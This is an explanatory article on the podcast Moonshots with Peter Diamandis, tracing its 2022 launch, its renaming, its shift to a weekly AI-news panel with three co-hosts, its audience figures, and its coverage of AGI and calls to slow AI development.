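# Moonshots with Peter Diamandis: origins, format changes and growth of the podcast

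## How did the podcast begin?

*Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* is a technology podcast that the American entrepreneur Peter Diamandis has hosted since October 2022. It began as *Moonshots & Mindsets*, an interview programme for entrepreneurs. By 2026 it was mainly a long video panel on AI news, with Diamandis and three regular co-hosts, known as the Mates, releasing several episodes most weeks. One recent title in PHD Ventures' episode list, *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis*, includes the phrase "Recursive Self-Improvement Arrives", which refers to AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems.

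Diamandis was born in New York in 1961 and studied engineering at MIT and medicine at Harvard. He has founded or co-founded more than 25 companies, many in spaceflight and longevity. In 1994 he launched XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions for technical goals. In 2008 he and the futurist Ray Kurzweil founded Singularity University, an education company that teaches leaders about fast-improving technologies. He also created Abundance360 (A360), a paid membership programme for executives that holds a yearly meeting called the Abundance Summit.

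A moonshot, a term that goes back to the Apollo programme, is an extremely ambitious project that aims for a very large improvement on a hard problem. PHD Ventures' *Moonshots and Mindsets with Peter Diamandis* (2022), an early list of the show's episodes with full notes, includes an example from episode 43. Rick Smith, who runs the Taser maker Axon, wanted to halve gun-related deaths between police and the public within ten years. In episode 25, Astro Teller, head of Alphabet's research company X, explained how to organise such projects. His advice included a "monkey first" strategy, which means starting with the part most likely to prove impossible. In a companion question session, he also argued that Google's usual system of objectives and measured results does not work for moonshots.

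XPRIZE is one way to pay for moonshots. A sponsor sets a hard target, puts up money and lets entrants choose the method. In StarTalk's *Incentivizing the Future with Peter Diamandis*, Diamandis and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson discussed an older model, the Orteig Prize, offered in 1919 for the first flight between New York and Paris.

Diamandis's abundance thesis is that technology makes once-scarce goods cheap and widely available. He set it out in *Abundance*, a 2012 book written with Steven Kotler, and its coverage on the podcast has generally been favorable. For episode 31, Diamandis invited Marian Tupy and Gale Pooley, who wrote *Superabundance*, to discuss commodities that have become cheaper.

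Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, though the show's hosts and guests disagree on the exact test. The topic had come up on the podcast by spring 2023, when Diamandis and Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, discussed in episode 36 whether language models would lead to AGI.

### The launch in October 2022

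Diamandis released a three-minute trailer on 4 October 2022 that gave the launch date as 6 October. The first five episodes came out a day early, on 5 October, according to PHD Ventures' *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* (2022). Diamandis also told subscribers to the email newsletter *Mindset Monday* that the podcast was starting on the 5th.

Diamandis explained the show's purpose most plainly in the launch-day newsletter. He complained that too few entrepreneurs were working on humanity's large problems, and named disease, climate change, education and food. The goal was to "inspire and guide entrepreneurs to create a hopeful, compelling, and abundant future". This is a founder's statement of intent, so it deserves some caution, but the early episodes fit it fairly well.

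Much of the rest of the newsletter explained how to enter a giveaway in which five subscribers would win a consulting session with Diamandis. Entrants had to follow the show on Apple Podcasts, rate it, write a review and email in a screenshot. Diamandis did not ask for positive ratings, but the prize gave entrants little reason to rate the show harshly.

In a review posted on the first day, AA³ (2022), in *Moonshots & Mindsets*, wrote that nobody is better than Diamandis at explaining where the world is going. Another listener that day looked forward to learning who the next guests would be. Nothing connects either review to the giveaway, but because a prize was on offer, the launch-day ratings are weak evidence of what listeners thought of the programme.

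The podcast's publisher is PHD Ventures, which has Peter H. Diamandis's initials, and the website on its listings is his. The show notes are therefore the makers' own account. They are good evidence of who appeared and when, but much weaker evidence of how important any of it was.

The five launch episodes run to about six hours in total:

- **#1, Elon Musk (one hour).** Diamandis and Musk discussed removing carbon from the atmosphere, along with population collapse. The notes direct listeners to the carbon-removal XPRIZE, so the first episode was already partly about one of Diamandis's own ventures.
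- **#2, Diamandis alone (54 minutes).** He told the story of founding Zero Gravity, a company that sells weightless flights, and of taking Stephen Hawking on one. The episode's title has Hawking flying "to Space", which is a stretch. Zero Gravity's passengers float inside an aeroplane.
- **#3, Tim Urban (1 hour 16 minutes).** Urban writes the blog *Wait But Why*. The conversation was about curiosity, the difference between passion and purpose, and whether a utopia is possible.
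- **#4, Tony Robbins (1 hour 38 minutes).** The motivational speaker, who had published a book on medicine with Diamandis earlier that year, talked about what it takes to be an entrepreneur, how philanthropy works and how to use patterns to predict the future.
- **#5, Sian Proctor (1 hour 18 minutes).** Proctor, a geology professor, was the first Black woman to pilot a spacecraft.

None of the five titles mentions AI.

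### The first twenty episodes

Diamandis then settled into a weekly schedule. Balaji Srinivasan, a former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, appeared on 13 October and attacked American regulators. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, followed on 20 October. The show had reached episode 20 by the end of December.

Advice on business and living well was the most common subject. Schmidt's episode was billed as a lesson in running a technology giant. In episode 13, the entrepreneur Naveen Jain gave a lesson on thinking like a billionaire, which included a framework for building a moonshot company and thoughts on raising children. Episode 20 closely matched the newsletter's promise of guidance. In it, Diamandis took questions one to one from five founders and aspiring founders, who asked when to give up on an idea, how to prepare for fundraising and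 how to combine building a company with family life.

The word "mindset" also recurs in the notes for Urban (a curiosity mindset), the Hawking story (the mindset for solving big problems) and Schmidt (the mindset for running a company like Google).

Longevity was the other big subject. The Harvard geneticist David Sinclair appeared twice, once to argue that ageing is a disease (#18) and once to answer questions about reversing it (#17). The DJ Steve Aoki also appeared in two episodes, one largely about sleep (#15) and one in which he explained his plan to be frozen after death (#14).

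Two of the five launch episodes were about space, and the subject returned in episode 19, when a group of more than 100 people asked Diamandis about space travel and living on other planets, among other topics. Cryptocurrency came up mostly through guests such as Srinivasan. The launch newsletter also named Michael Saylor, a software executive and prominent Bitcoin investor, as an upcoming guest. Episode 11, with Salim Ismail, included discussion of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

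The early episodes discussed AI but seldom named it in their titles. Among episodes 1 to 7 and 11 to 20, only two titles mention it: #11, which also names Twitter and American democracy, and #16, in which Mostaque called AI a huge opportunity for entrepreneurs. Guests discussed AI a little more than the titles suggest. Schmidt talked about an AI arms race between the United States and China, and Srinivasan about whether machine translation would unite people or divide them. AI got limited attention partly because the podcast launched eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

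Titles are a rough measure because PHD Ventures sometimes changed them. Episode 53, an interview with Ben Lamm about bringing back extinct species, is titled "How AI Is Helping Solve Extinction" in one list. In another, the title refers to a company worth $1.5 billion and doesn't mention AI.

### From *Moonshots & Mindsets* to *Moonshots*

The podcast dropped the second half of its name about a year in. There is no known announcement of the change or stated reason for it, so the date has to be inferred from small clues on the show's pages.

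The podcast's old name still appears above an episode list that ends with episode 59, which was released on 17 August 2023 according to PHD Ventures' *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* (2023). A page archived in April 2024 uses the new name, so the name appears to have changed in the roughly eight months between those dates.

The show notes suggest that the podcast changed its name in September 2023. On its Winamp page, *Moonshots and Mindsets with Peter Diamandis*, the notes for each episode end with links to Diamandis's accounts, and the last link is labelled with the show's name. The label is "Moonshots and Mindsets" up to episode 64, on 14 September 2023, and "Moonshots" from episode 65, a week later. The old label reappears once, for a Tony Robbins interview on 19 October. This looks more like someone pasting from an old template than a decision to restore the old name, since a bonus session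 with Robbins released the same day has the new label.

The title most likely changed between 14 and 21 September 2023. This is an inference from link labels, so the official title could have changed somewhat earlier or later.

The short name was already in use by then. Several months before the label changed, listeners could get a discount on a probiotic with the code MOONSHOTS, and in June 2023 the mattress-cover company Eight Sleep was running an offer under the same word. PHD Ventures had also begun to change the episode titles, which opened with the episode number up to #42 and put it at the end, after the hook, from #43. A shorter name would fit with that change, and may have been adopted only for convenience.

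Diamandis seems to have remained interested in mindsets after the label changed. On 5 October 2023, two weeks after the change and exactly a year after the launch, he released a conversation of more than three hours on the subject with Roger Hamilton, who runs an education company for entrepreneurs. They discussed seven mindsets, including the moonshot and abundance mindsets.

The word "Moonshots" has since been used outside the podcast. Moonshots LIVE's *An invitation from befores & afters* advertised a day of live competitions that Diamandis would host in Los Angeles in September 2026.

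### Three descriptions of the show

The makers have described the podcast in three ways, each for a different kind of listener. At launch, they addressed current and aspiring entrepreneurs, promising inspiration and guidance so that listeners would go and build something.

The second description, which opens with "From space travel to longevity", is clearly a rewrite of the launch material. The newsletter's complaint about a shortage of entrepreneurs solving grand challenges became one about a shortage of people finding solutions to them. A line about orienting a whole generation towards the world's biggest problems comes almost word for word from the trailer. The description adds an offer from Diamandis and his friends to share "everything we know about pursuing your Moonshot", which is still a promise of practical help but no longer requires the listener to have a company.

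The third describes the show as "Tracking the future of technology and how it impacts humanity". It offers listeners information without asking them to start a company or pursue a moonshot, and it no longer mentions the grand challenges. Most of the remaining text covers Diamandis's place on *Fortune*'s list of great leaders and his work as a founder, investor and author. The mission is still to uplift humanity through technology, but it is now presented as Diamandis's own, which listeners can join.

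The switch from the second description to the third is hard to date because podcast apps refresh their copies at different times. In January 2025, the Winamp page, *Moonshots and Mindsets with Peter Diamandis*, still had the second description, the old name and the "Finance" category. By February 2025, PHD Ventures' *Moonshots with Peter Diamandis* on Fountain, another app, had the third. If those copies were reasonably current, the description changed about a year after the content did, since Diamandis and Ismail had begun a series on the latest technology news in February 2024.

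Some admirers still recommend the podcast much as it was originally presented. ELI, an organisation that teaches entrepreneurial thinking, described it in a June 2026 newsletter item, *Moonshots Podcast with Peter Diamandis*, as practice in spotting opportunities where others see disruption.

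## How did interviews give way to a video news panel, and how far did the audience grow?

For its first sixteen months, *Moonshots* was mostly Diamandis talking to one guest at a time. The news panel grew out of occasional news conversations with a returning guest, Salim Ismail, and came to fill most of the schedule during 2025. Diamandis kept doing interviews, but by that autumn he rarely did one alone.

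### From single guests to a news review

Early in the podcast's run, Diamandis often released two episodes with the same guest, usually on the same day. One was a conversation and the other was an "AMA" (ask me anything) session in which the guest took questions. The two David Sinclair episodes, both released on 22 December 2022, ran for 57 and 27 minutes, according to an episode list for Moonshots. Amber Straughn, a NASA astrophysicist, had a pair in February 2023. Pairing filled the schedule with little extra work, especially when the guest was already appearing at an event. Five of the six episodes released in April 2023 came from that year's Abundance Summit.

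In 2023 Diamandis also recorded live on Twitter Spaces, Twitter's audio chat rooms. In #28, on 9 February, he and the financier Anthony Scaramucci discussed the economy and education for 91 minutes. In #36, on 6 April, he and Emad Mostaque discussed a petition to halt AI training. Episode #36 was closer to the later news format than anything else from the period, because it depended on a current event as much as on the guest.

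Ismail appeared more regularly that spring. He had been the founding executive director of Singularity University, and he and Diamandis had just written *Exponential Organizations 2.0*, a book about companies that grow unusually fast. They devoted a four-part series to the book, episodes #44 to #47, in May and June 2023.

The news review began on 22 February 2024 with #87, "Latest AI News, Apple Vision Pro & Bitcoin Surge". According to a second list for Moonshots, the two men spent 68 minutes on the week's technology stories. The review was not yet a regular feature. Of the thirteen episodes from #113 to #125, released between August and October 2024, Moonshots and Mindsets lists only one with Ismail, a review of AI, Bitcoin, robotics and biotech. The pair returned in November to discuss the American election result, and twice in December, on consecutive days.

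These conversations changed how quickly Diamandis published. An interview could wait for weeks. He recorded one with Naveen Jain on 22 July 2024 and released it on 26 September, whereas the election episode came out the day after he and Ismail recorded it. News goes stale, so a news show has to come out quickly and often, which probably explains much of the later growth in the number of episodes.

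### How the Mates arrived

The earliest known WTF episode is #162, from 4 April 2025, although the label may be slightly older. A listener's notes on Moonshots' *Apple's AI Crisis & ChatGPT's World Domination* (2025) describe it as a WTF episode with Ismail and Dave Blundin, which makes it Blundin's first known appearance on the news panel. The segment's name varied at first. One copy of the notes to #170, Moonshots' *The Trillion Dollar AI Reset* (2025), calls it "WTF Just Happened In Tech", while Moonshots' Audible copy has "WTF is Happening in Tech This Week". Diamandis was using the first version on air in 2026.

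Blundin founded the venture capital firm Link Ventures. His biography in the show notes credits him with co-founding 23 companies, at least five of which reached valuations above $100 million. On the panel he mostly talks about money and business strategy. In #162 the hosts argued over OpenAI's plan to raise money at a valuation of $300 billion. Ismail would not have invested at that price. Blundin thought the AI boom justified it, but said nobody knew whether the companies building the underlying models would win. He suggested that SoftBank, the Japanese investor behind the deal, might not need a large return on OpenAI itself if the deal anchored 20 or 30 investments in more specialised AI companies.

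Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist who studied physics at Harvard and founded the company Reified, had joined by episode #185 in July 2025. He provides most of the technical explanation. In a March 2026 discussion of OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that lets an AI agent work around the clock, he said that language models came first, then models trained to reason, then agents like OpenClaw, which build on both. He expected each new layer to spread faster than the last because it could use everything beneath it.

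Ismail runs OpenExO, which advises organisations on change, and he tends to ask how a development will affect companies and governments. In the same discussion he argued that firms should build a separate, AI-run operation at their edge and move work into it, because existing organisations rely too much on people passing work to each other. He was also writing a paper on the idea, so his commentary overlaps with his consulting.

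None of the three stopped being a guest on a clear date. Around October 2025, the podcast database Rephonic still listed Diamandis as the only host and Blundin and Wissner-Gross as recent guests. The episode credits are better evidence of their roles. Of the 20 latest Moonshots episodes listed on the podcast app Castbox in December 2025, 19 featured at least one of the three and ten featured all of them. The one episode without any of them was a conversation with Eric Schmidt and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li.

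Those credits also show that the panel absorbed much of the interview programme. Blundin had joined Diamandis to interview Schmidt in #183 and OpenAI's Kevin Weil in #189. By late summer 2026, guests more commonly joined the news panel. Of the nine panel episodes from 18 August to 17 September, seven had at least one guest, and Mostaque appeared in five. The old format continued in a 50-minute conversation between Diamandis and Martine Rothblatt, the founder of United Therapeutics, recorded in July and released in mid-September.

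In a five-star Apple Podcasts review from 2025, one listener called the addition of Wissner-Gross to the line-up "a home run" but wanted Ismail removed.

The audience question session also returned on 13 September 2026, when all four hosts answered questions for 87 minutes in #289. The notes for several earlier episodes had invited people to sign up. In the 2022 sessions, the questions had mostly gone to a visiting celebrity, though Diamandis answered them himself in two episodes that December. By 2026, the regular hosts were enough of a draw to answer the questions as a group.

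### A WTF episode from March 2026

Episode 235, Moonshots' *Financializing Super Intelligence, Amazon's $50B Late Fee* (2026), came out on 5 March and ran for 137 minutes. It opened with about a minute of excerpts from the discussion, mostly on Amazon's conditional offer to invest $35 billion in OpenAI. Diamandis then introduced the other three panelists and said they were now making two such episodes a week but still felt they were leaving stories out.

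Diamandis chooses at least the lead story. One lead was that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had dropped a 2023 pledge not to train advanced AI unless it could guarantee safety. He put it at the top of the AI news because he thought it very significant. He summarised it in a few sentences and asked the others for their views, sometimes calling on them by name.

They disagreed about what had gone wrong. Ismail said safety usually loses when companies are racing. Blundin thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted rules and had given way because there were none, and he compared the change to Google's drift from its early promises about privacy. Wissner-Gross rejected the premise, arguing that no single company could ever have guaranteed safety and that it would have to come from competition between the labs. When Diamandis wondered whether safety might emerge without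 anyone designing it, Ismail said he saw no mechanism for that.

Later Blundin argued that a body such as Congress, the United Nations or NATO had perhaps a few months to set some rules. Ismail said these were probably "the three most toothless entities on the planet". The panel did not settle the matter, and by then the conversation had strayed into Iran, Venezuela and American football. After about sixteen minutes Diamandis said they would continue with the Anthropic story, and the first promotional break began.

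The break advertised Diamandis's weekly newsletter. The same words appear between thirteen and fourteen minutes into #240, Moonshots' *NVIDIA's $1 Trillion Prediction, Anthropic Beats OpenAI, Tesla vs. TSMC* (2026), released on 21 March, so the spot is almost certainly a recording that the producers insert. Topics in the rest of #235 included Meta's $100 billion chip deal with AMD and an AI assistant that Burger King had put in its employees' headsets.

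Episode 240 better illustrates the show's use of visuals. After several minutes of chat about travel and that month's Abundance Summit, Diamandis promised "a full presentation" on the previous three days and began playing clips from a speech by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He paused one to point out a red line on a chart showing OpenClaw overtaking much older software projects. The co-hosts can also usefully question the slides. When Diamandis presented Huang's figure of $1 trillion as revenue by 2027, Blundin objected that it was bookings, which Nvidia would turn into revenue over time, and that it covered two years.

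In most of their arguments, the hosts disagree about causes, prices and remedies but share the belief that AI is advancing extremely fast and will change nearly everything. An Australian listener who enjoyed the show wrote in 2025 that the panel seemed to "live in a bubble and not the real world".

### More episodes, and longer ones

The release rate barely moved for two and a half years. It rose only after the WTF panel began.

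| Period | Episodes added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| #5 (5 October 2022) to #54 (13 July 2023) | 49 | 5.3 |
| #54 to #170 (8 May 2025) | 116 | 5.3 |
| #170 to #220 (6 January 2026) | 50 | 6.3 |
| #220 to #291 (17 September 2026) | 71 | 8.5 |

Episode numbers are a good enough basis for this because the podcast has only a few unnumbered extras. The Winamp page had 130 entries when its newest episode was #125. The 2026 average also fits Diamandis's remark to listeners in March that the show was publishing "almost twice a week".

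The pace picked up again in the summer. The hosts recorded #273, Moonshots' *The Hugging Face Breach, Moonshot AI Valued at $20B* (2026), on 23 July and reached #291 eight weeks later, a rate of about ten episodes a month. The dated series stops there. A projection from the show's average pace for the year puts it at roughly #313 by early December 2026.

Episodes also grew longer. Episodes #12 to #41, released between November 2022 and April 2023, averaged about 63 minutes, and none reached two hours. Episode 170, a WTF episode from May 2025, was still only 77 minutes. The nine panels released between 18 August and 17 September 2026 averaged 2 hours 22 minutes, according to the running times listed for Moonshots. The shortest was just under two hours, and the longest, on whether to slow down AI, was 2 hours 44 minutes.

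In October 2024, Diamandis released a three-and-a-half-hour history of XPRIZE as a one-off for an anniversary. By 2026, two-hour episodes were ordinary weekday releases.

Together, the two changes increased the amount of material for a regular listener to keep up with from about six hours a month in the winter of 2022–23 to nearly 24 hours in the month to 17 September 2026. A Castbox user named Craig was already complaining about the length in 2025, writing in September that an episode was 50 minutes too long and in November that the show "could be done inside 1 hour".

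### Is it a YouTube show?

Diamandis has linked to his YouTube account in the show notes since early 2023, so video predates the panel format. The panel episodes depend on it more than the interviews did. Someone who only listens can follow an interview without missing much, but cannot see the slides that the panel discusses. The producers partly addressed this in September 2025, when the notes to several episodes included a link to download the week's slides.

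The evidence does not fully support calling the podcast "YouTube-first". Its makers describe it as a podcast, and the page for their live event refers to the hosts "talking into microphones". The notes to recent episodes list Apple before YouTube as places to listen. The video and audio versions also share one numbering sequence, in which the video of the February 2026 episode *Top AI News* is #231.

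Audio listeners also don't seem to wait long. Eight of the nine late-summer panels reached the audio feed at full length the day after recording, so YouTube viewers could have seen those eight about a day earlier at most. We would need the videos' exact upload times to tell whether they did.

Audience size provides a stronger case for putting YouTube first. In episode #240, Diamandis said the show was "almost at 500,000 subscribers" and asked people to turn on notifications. He didn't name the platform, but he was almost certainly talking about YouTube. In audio, the podcast ranked 180th in Apple's American business chart around October 2025 and had 1,296 subscribers on Castbox two months later. These figures can't give a ratio of viewers to listeners, because Castbox is one app among many and a chart position doesn't measure audience size. They suggest, however, that the show is considerably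 more prominent on YouTube than in podcast apps.

### How large is the audience?

The publicly available figures give a rough idea of the podcast's size in late 2025 and early 2026. They don't show how fast it grew, because no single measure is available for more than one date.

| Date | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| About October 2025 | Apple business chart, United States | 180th |
| About October 2025 | Apple business chart, United Kingdom | 111th |
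| About October 2025 | Apple business chart, South Korea | 76th |
| About October 2025 | Average listener rating | 4.9 out of 5, from about 1,100 ratings |
| December 2025 | Castbox subscribers | 1,296 |
| December 2025 | Castbox plays, all episodes | 47,671 |
| March 2026 | Subscribers, according to Diamandis | Almost 500,000 |
| Undated | People reached, according to the podcast's website | Over 1 million |

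The website's figure is the largest and the least informative. It refers to "entrepreneurs and innovators", but the site doesn't give a date or period, or explain how they were identified. "Reach" in marketing usually means everyone who might have come across something, so the figure could include newsletter readers and Diamandis's social media followers as well as people who play the podcast. The claim can't be checked, but it could be true, since half a million subscribers, viewers who never subscribe and the audio audience might well add up to a million people over a year.

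Adding up the other numbers would not produce a better estimate. A subscriber may not have watched since subscribing. One person can generate hundreds of views or plays, and a podcast app may download episodes that nobody opens. Someone who subscribes on YouTube, listens on Castbox and reads the newsletter would be counted three times in a combined total.

Chart positions have a different problem, since they depend on the competition. The podcast ranked higher in South Korea than in the United States, but it may well have had many more American listeners. Diamandis often introduces *Moonshots* as the "number one podcast" in AI and exponential technology without saying which ranking he means. Its 180th place in Apple's American business chart does not support the claim, although that chart covers a broader field.

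Castbox's total averages about 219 plays per episode across the 218 episodes then listed. That average would not show any growth, because it combines plays from 2022 with plays from 2025.

Tracing the audience's growth properly would require YouTube subscriber counts at regular intervals from 2022, views for the most popular episodes at a similar time after release, and monthly audio downloads. PHD Ventures presumably has all three. Rephonic sells estimates of some of these figures to advertisers, but its free page omits them. The show had nearly 500,000 YouTube subscribers in March 2026, a good sign that it had become popular by then, but without the other data we can't tell whether the news panel was the reason.

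## When did AGI become the main subject, and how does the show treat it?

AI became a regular subject of *Moonshots* in spring 2023 and its main one by the end of 2025, when news panels filled most of the schedule. AGI first appeared in an episode title in November 2023, and most titles still don't mention it.

### Counting the titles

In the counts below, a title qualifies if it contains "AI", "A.I.", "AGI" or "artificial intelligence" as a separate term. "SpaceX AI" qualifies, but "OpenAI" and model names such as GPT-5.5 do not. The counts leave out unnumbered extras.

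| Episodes | Released | Titles with AI or AGI | Titles with AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 to #20 | October to December 2022 | 3 of 20 | 0 |
| #21 to #34 | January to March 2023 | 0 of 14 | 0 |
| #35 to #54 | March to July 2023 | 11 of 20 | 0 |
| #63 to #82 | September 2023 to January 2024 | 6 of 20 | 1 |
| #123 to #128, #137, #138 | October to December 2024 | 5 of 8 | 1 |
| #214 to #221 | December 2025 to January 2026 | 7 of 8 | 3 |
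| #244 to #263 | April to June 2026 | 13 of 20 | 3 |

The show's attention to AI first jumped in late March 2023. No Moonshots title listed between 5 January and 23 March mentions AI. On 30 March, sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Diamandis published "AI & GPT-4 Revolutionize Education", an interview with Sal Khan, whose Khan Academy was launching an AI tutor. GPT-4 probably wasn't the only cause. Diamandis filmed that episode and episodes #37 to #41 at the Abundance Summit, so the summit's programme also shaped what listeners heard that spring.

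The change then partly reversed. Four titles in a row mentioned AI in August and September 2023, but seven of the ten episodes from #73 to #82 were about health, according to PHD Ventures, covering sleep, American healthcare, ageing, diet, exercise, fasting and longevity practices. Some of this coverage promoted XPRIZE's $101 million competition on healthy ageing, which launched that November.

AI became a regular subject in 2023, but it was not yet the main one. The 2024 sample is small and has a gap, so the date it became the main subject is uncertain. It certainly was by December 2025. Seven of the eight titles in that winter's list for Moonshots pass the test, and the eighth, which begins with "GPT 5.2 Release", is also about AI.

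The strict rule also understates the change in 2026. Seven of the 20 titles in the April to June block fail it, but five of those name an AI company or model, and counting them would bring the total to 18. The other two are for interviews with Uber's chief executive about robotaxis and with David Sinclair about longevity. News titles may overstate the change, though, because they usually list about three stories and so have more chances to mention AI than the title of a single interview.

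The earliest known episode with AGI in its title is "Who Will Govern the Future of AGI?", an unnumbered conversation with Emad Mostaque from 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The first numbered one is #79, in which Diamandis spoke to Elon Musk on 4 January 2024.

The show's titles have since used other terms alongside AGI for much the same expected event. Of the 29 titles between #234 and #263 on PHD Ventures' list, three include AGI, three include recursive self-improvement and four include "singularity", a term for the point at which technology changes too fast for anyone to predict what follows. By 2026 the show gave at least as much attention to what AI would do after matching people as to whether it had matched them.

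### The warnings of 2023

The first episode mainly about AI risk was #36, on 6 April 2023. Mostaque had signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought a halt was "hyper-critical for our security", in the words of the episode's title. Four months earlier he had told the same audience that AI was a huge opportunity for entrepreneurs. The two positions are compatible, because the halt would have applied only to the most powerful systems.

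The chapter headings suggest that he and Diamandis spent about 24 of the 70 minutes on whether to slow down. They then turned to people abusing AI and to competition between economies.

Episode #39, released two weeks later, was a panel from the summit titled "Should We Be Fearful of Artificial Intelligence?" The three guests all had AI businesses. They were Mostaque, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI, and Andrew Ng, who runs Landing AI. Despite the title, the chapter headings in the notes are mainly about how to educate people about new technology, whether any industry is safe from disruption, and whether AI will produce the first trillionaire.

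Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who writes about happiness, gave the year's strongest warning in episode 51, on 22 June. PHD Ventures billed the episode as an "urgent wake-up call", and he and Diamandis discussed whether humanity needed saving from AI. They discussed governance only in the last nineteen minutes of an hour and three quarters. Gawdat returned in July to discuss happiness, including how AI might affect it.

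In September Diamandis released two short episodes on the same day, each an interview with an AI system. In one, he discussed public fears of job losses and deepfakes with PeterBot, an imitation of himself. In the other, he used a "doomsday AI" trained on negative news to argue that gloomy press coverage might be distorting people's view of technology. The interview could illustrate that argument but not test it, because the system had been trained to be gloomy. Mostaque and Gawdat had also given reasons for concern that did not depend on news coverage.

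### Hinton and Kurzweil in 2024

Diamandis brought Geoffrey Hinton and Ray Kurzweil together at the 2024 Abundance Summit and released the conversation that spring as episode 95. Hinton helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. The episode is titled *Ray Kurzweil & Geoff Hinton Debate the Future of AI* (2024), but according to a summary of it, they largely agreed about what AI could do and when. Hinton said progress had been faster than everyone except Kurzweil had expected.

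Hinton and Kurzweil disagreed more about whether a mind can be copied. Hinton thinks that brains are analogue and that nobody can reproduce one. Engineers can copy a digital network to another machine because it is a set of numbers, but a person's knowledge depends on one particular brain. If Hinton is right, people can't escape death by copying themselves into a computer.

Hinton was more willing to attribute experience to machines. He rejected the idea that subjective experience is a show in an "inner theater" that only its owner can watch. In his view, chatbots already have subjective experience in the same functional sense as people. His claim is as much about what "subjective experience" means as about chatbots, so nothing a chatbot does will persuade someone who believes in the inner theater.

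The disagreement with the most direct consequences for policy was over open-source models, which anyone can download and change. Hinton strongly opposed releasing them, while Kurzweil was more neutral.

In #96, another summit session, Center for Humane Technology co-founder Tristan Harris made the case for concern more directly. He argued that AI's benefits can't be separated from its risks. For example, he said, an AI that knows enough biology to be an excellent tutor also knows enough to help someone make a bioweapon. This link between benefits and risks is a serious problem for the abundance thesis.

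According to the summary of Moonshots' *AI Panel Discussion* (2024), Gawdat was asked about slowing down and said fear and greed made it impossible. Mostaque defended open-source AI as a way to use resources efficiently. The session lasted 29 minutes, including audience questions.

### Has AGI arrived?

Guests and hosts have disagreed about whether AGI has arrived, and their answers over time do not suggest a growing consensus. Gawdat said in episode #153, in February 2025, that AGI was already here. That December, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, appeared in an episode with "The AGI Race Is Fake" in its title. The panel debated whether AGI had arrived in #227, in February 2026. Kurzweil said in #261, on 3 June, that it was close but not here.

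In September, according to the notes for Moonshots, the hosts and Mostaque discussed a declaration by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that AGI had arrived. Huang has an interest in whether people believe this, because his company sells the chips that AI companies use. A week earlier, the panel had discussed a "four-month AGI timeline" from Altman, which would end around the start of 2027 if counted from that episode.

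Much of the dispute is about how to test for AGI. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029, and he has usually tied the date to a demanding form of the Turing test, in which a judge who questions a machine and a person can't tell which is which. His answer in June was consistent with that forecast. A chapter heading in an October 2024 episode had described his predictions as conservative.

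Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a stricter standard for AGI. *The Free Press Journal* reported in *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system could fail that test even if it could imitate a person perfectly in conversation. The panel discussed his forecast that AGI will arrive in 2029 in #260.

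The episode about Huang also covered OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids that no human mathematician had solved. For people who judge AI by its best work, the result is strong evidence that AGI has arrived, but people who require the full range of human abilities would also need evidence from other tasks.

The show notes mostly give a guest's verdict on AGI without the test the guest used, so it is hard to tell whether Gawdat in 2025 and Kurzweil in 2026 disagreed about AI itself or only about what counts as AGI.

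### Musk's forecasts

Musk has appeared repeatedly since the first episode, and his 2026 appearances dealt mostly with AI and robots. Diamandis and Dave Blundin recorded episode 220 with him on 22 December 2025 and released it two weeks later. In nearly three hours, they covered the timeline for AGI, competition with China, jobs, clean energy and humanoid robots.

Musk's most measurable prediction came in #239, a 24-minute conversation released on 17 March 2026. He forecast that the economy would grow tenfold within a decade, driven by robots such as Tesla's Optimus 3. That would require average growth of about 26% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace of the world economy, tenfold growth would take 78 years. The deadline is March 2036, but a few years of ordinary growth would make the forecast very unlikely to come true.

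He also said that recursive self-improvement had already begun and that AI would far exceed human intelligence. He said the growth would lead to a "universal high income", enough for everyone to live well, and eventually make money irrelevant.

Ten days earlier, in #236, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang had raised a difficulty with the income part of this. Yang thought a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, has to come first. He also thought jobs were disappearing quickly while American politics was too dysfunctional to respond, and he discussed ways around the problem, from donations by billionaires to changing how parties choose candidates. Even if Musk is right about growth, someone still has to decide who receives the money, which Yang's episode covered more fully than Musk's forecast did.

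The show is quicker to celebrate a forecast that comes true than to revisit one that hasn't. The title of #282, in August 2026, included "Elon's 100X Prediction Lands", referring to a prediction about AI's intelligence. The notes don't include the date of the original prediction or how anyone measured a hundredfold increase in intelligence. The closest 2026 title to a failed forecast is that of #259, in May, when the panel covered Altman walking back a "job apocalypse".

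### How the hosts answered calls to slow down

After #36, episodes rarely focused on a deliberate slowdown until summer 2026. On 8 June, the panel recorded #263, about the arrival of recursive self-improvement and a global pause associated with Anthropic. The two subjects are related because the faster AI improves itself, the less time people may have to find problems in one model before the next arrives.

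Four of the eleven episodes from #281 to #291 returned to the subject. In #282 the panel discussed a pause in training at OpenAI. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company had paused some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks, though the episode's title describes a pause in "frontier training". In #286 the hosts discussed proposals to ban superintelligence. In #288 they spent 2 hours 44 minutes on slowing down, with Mostaque as a guest. In #291 they discussed the labs' own wish to slow down, without a guest.

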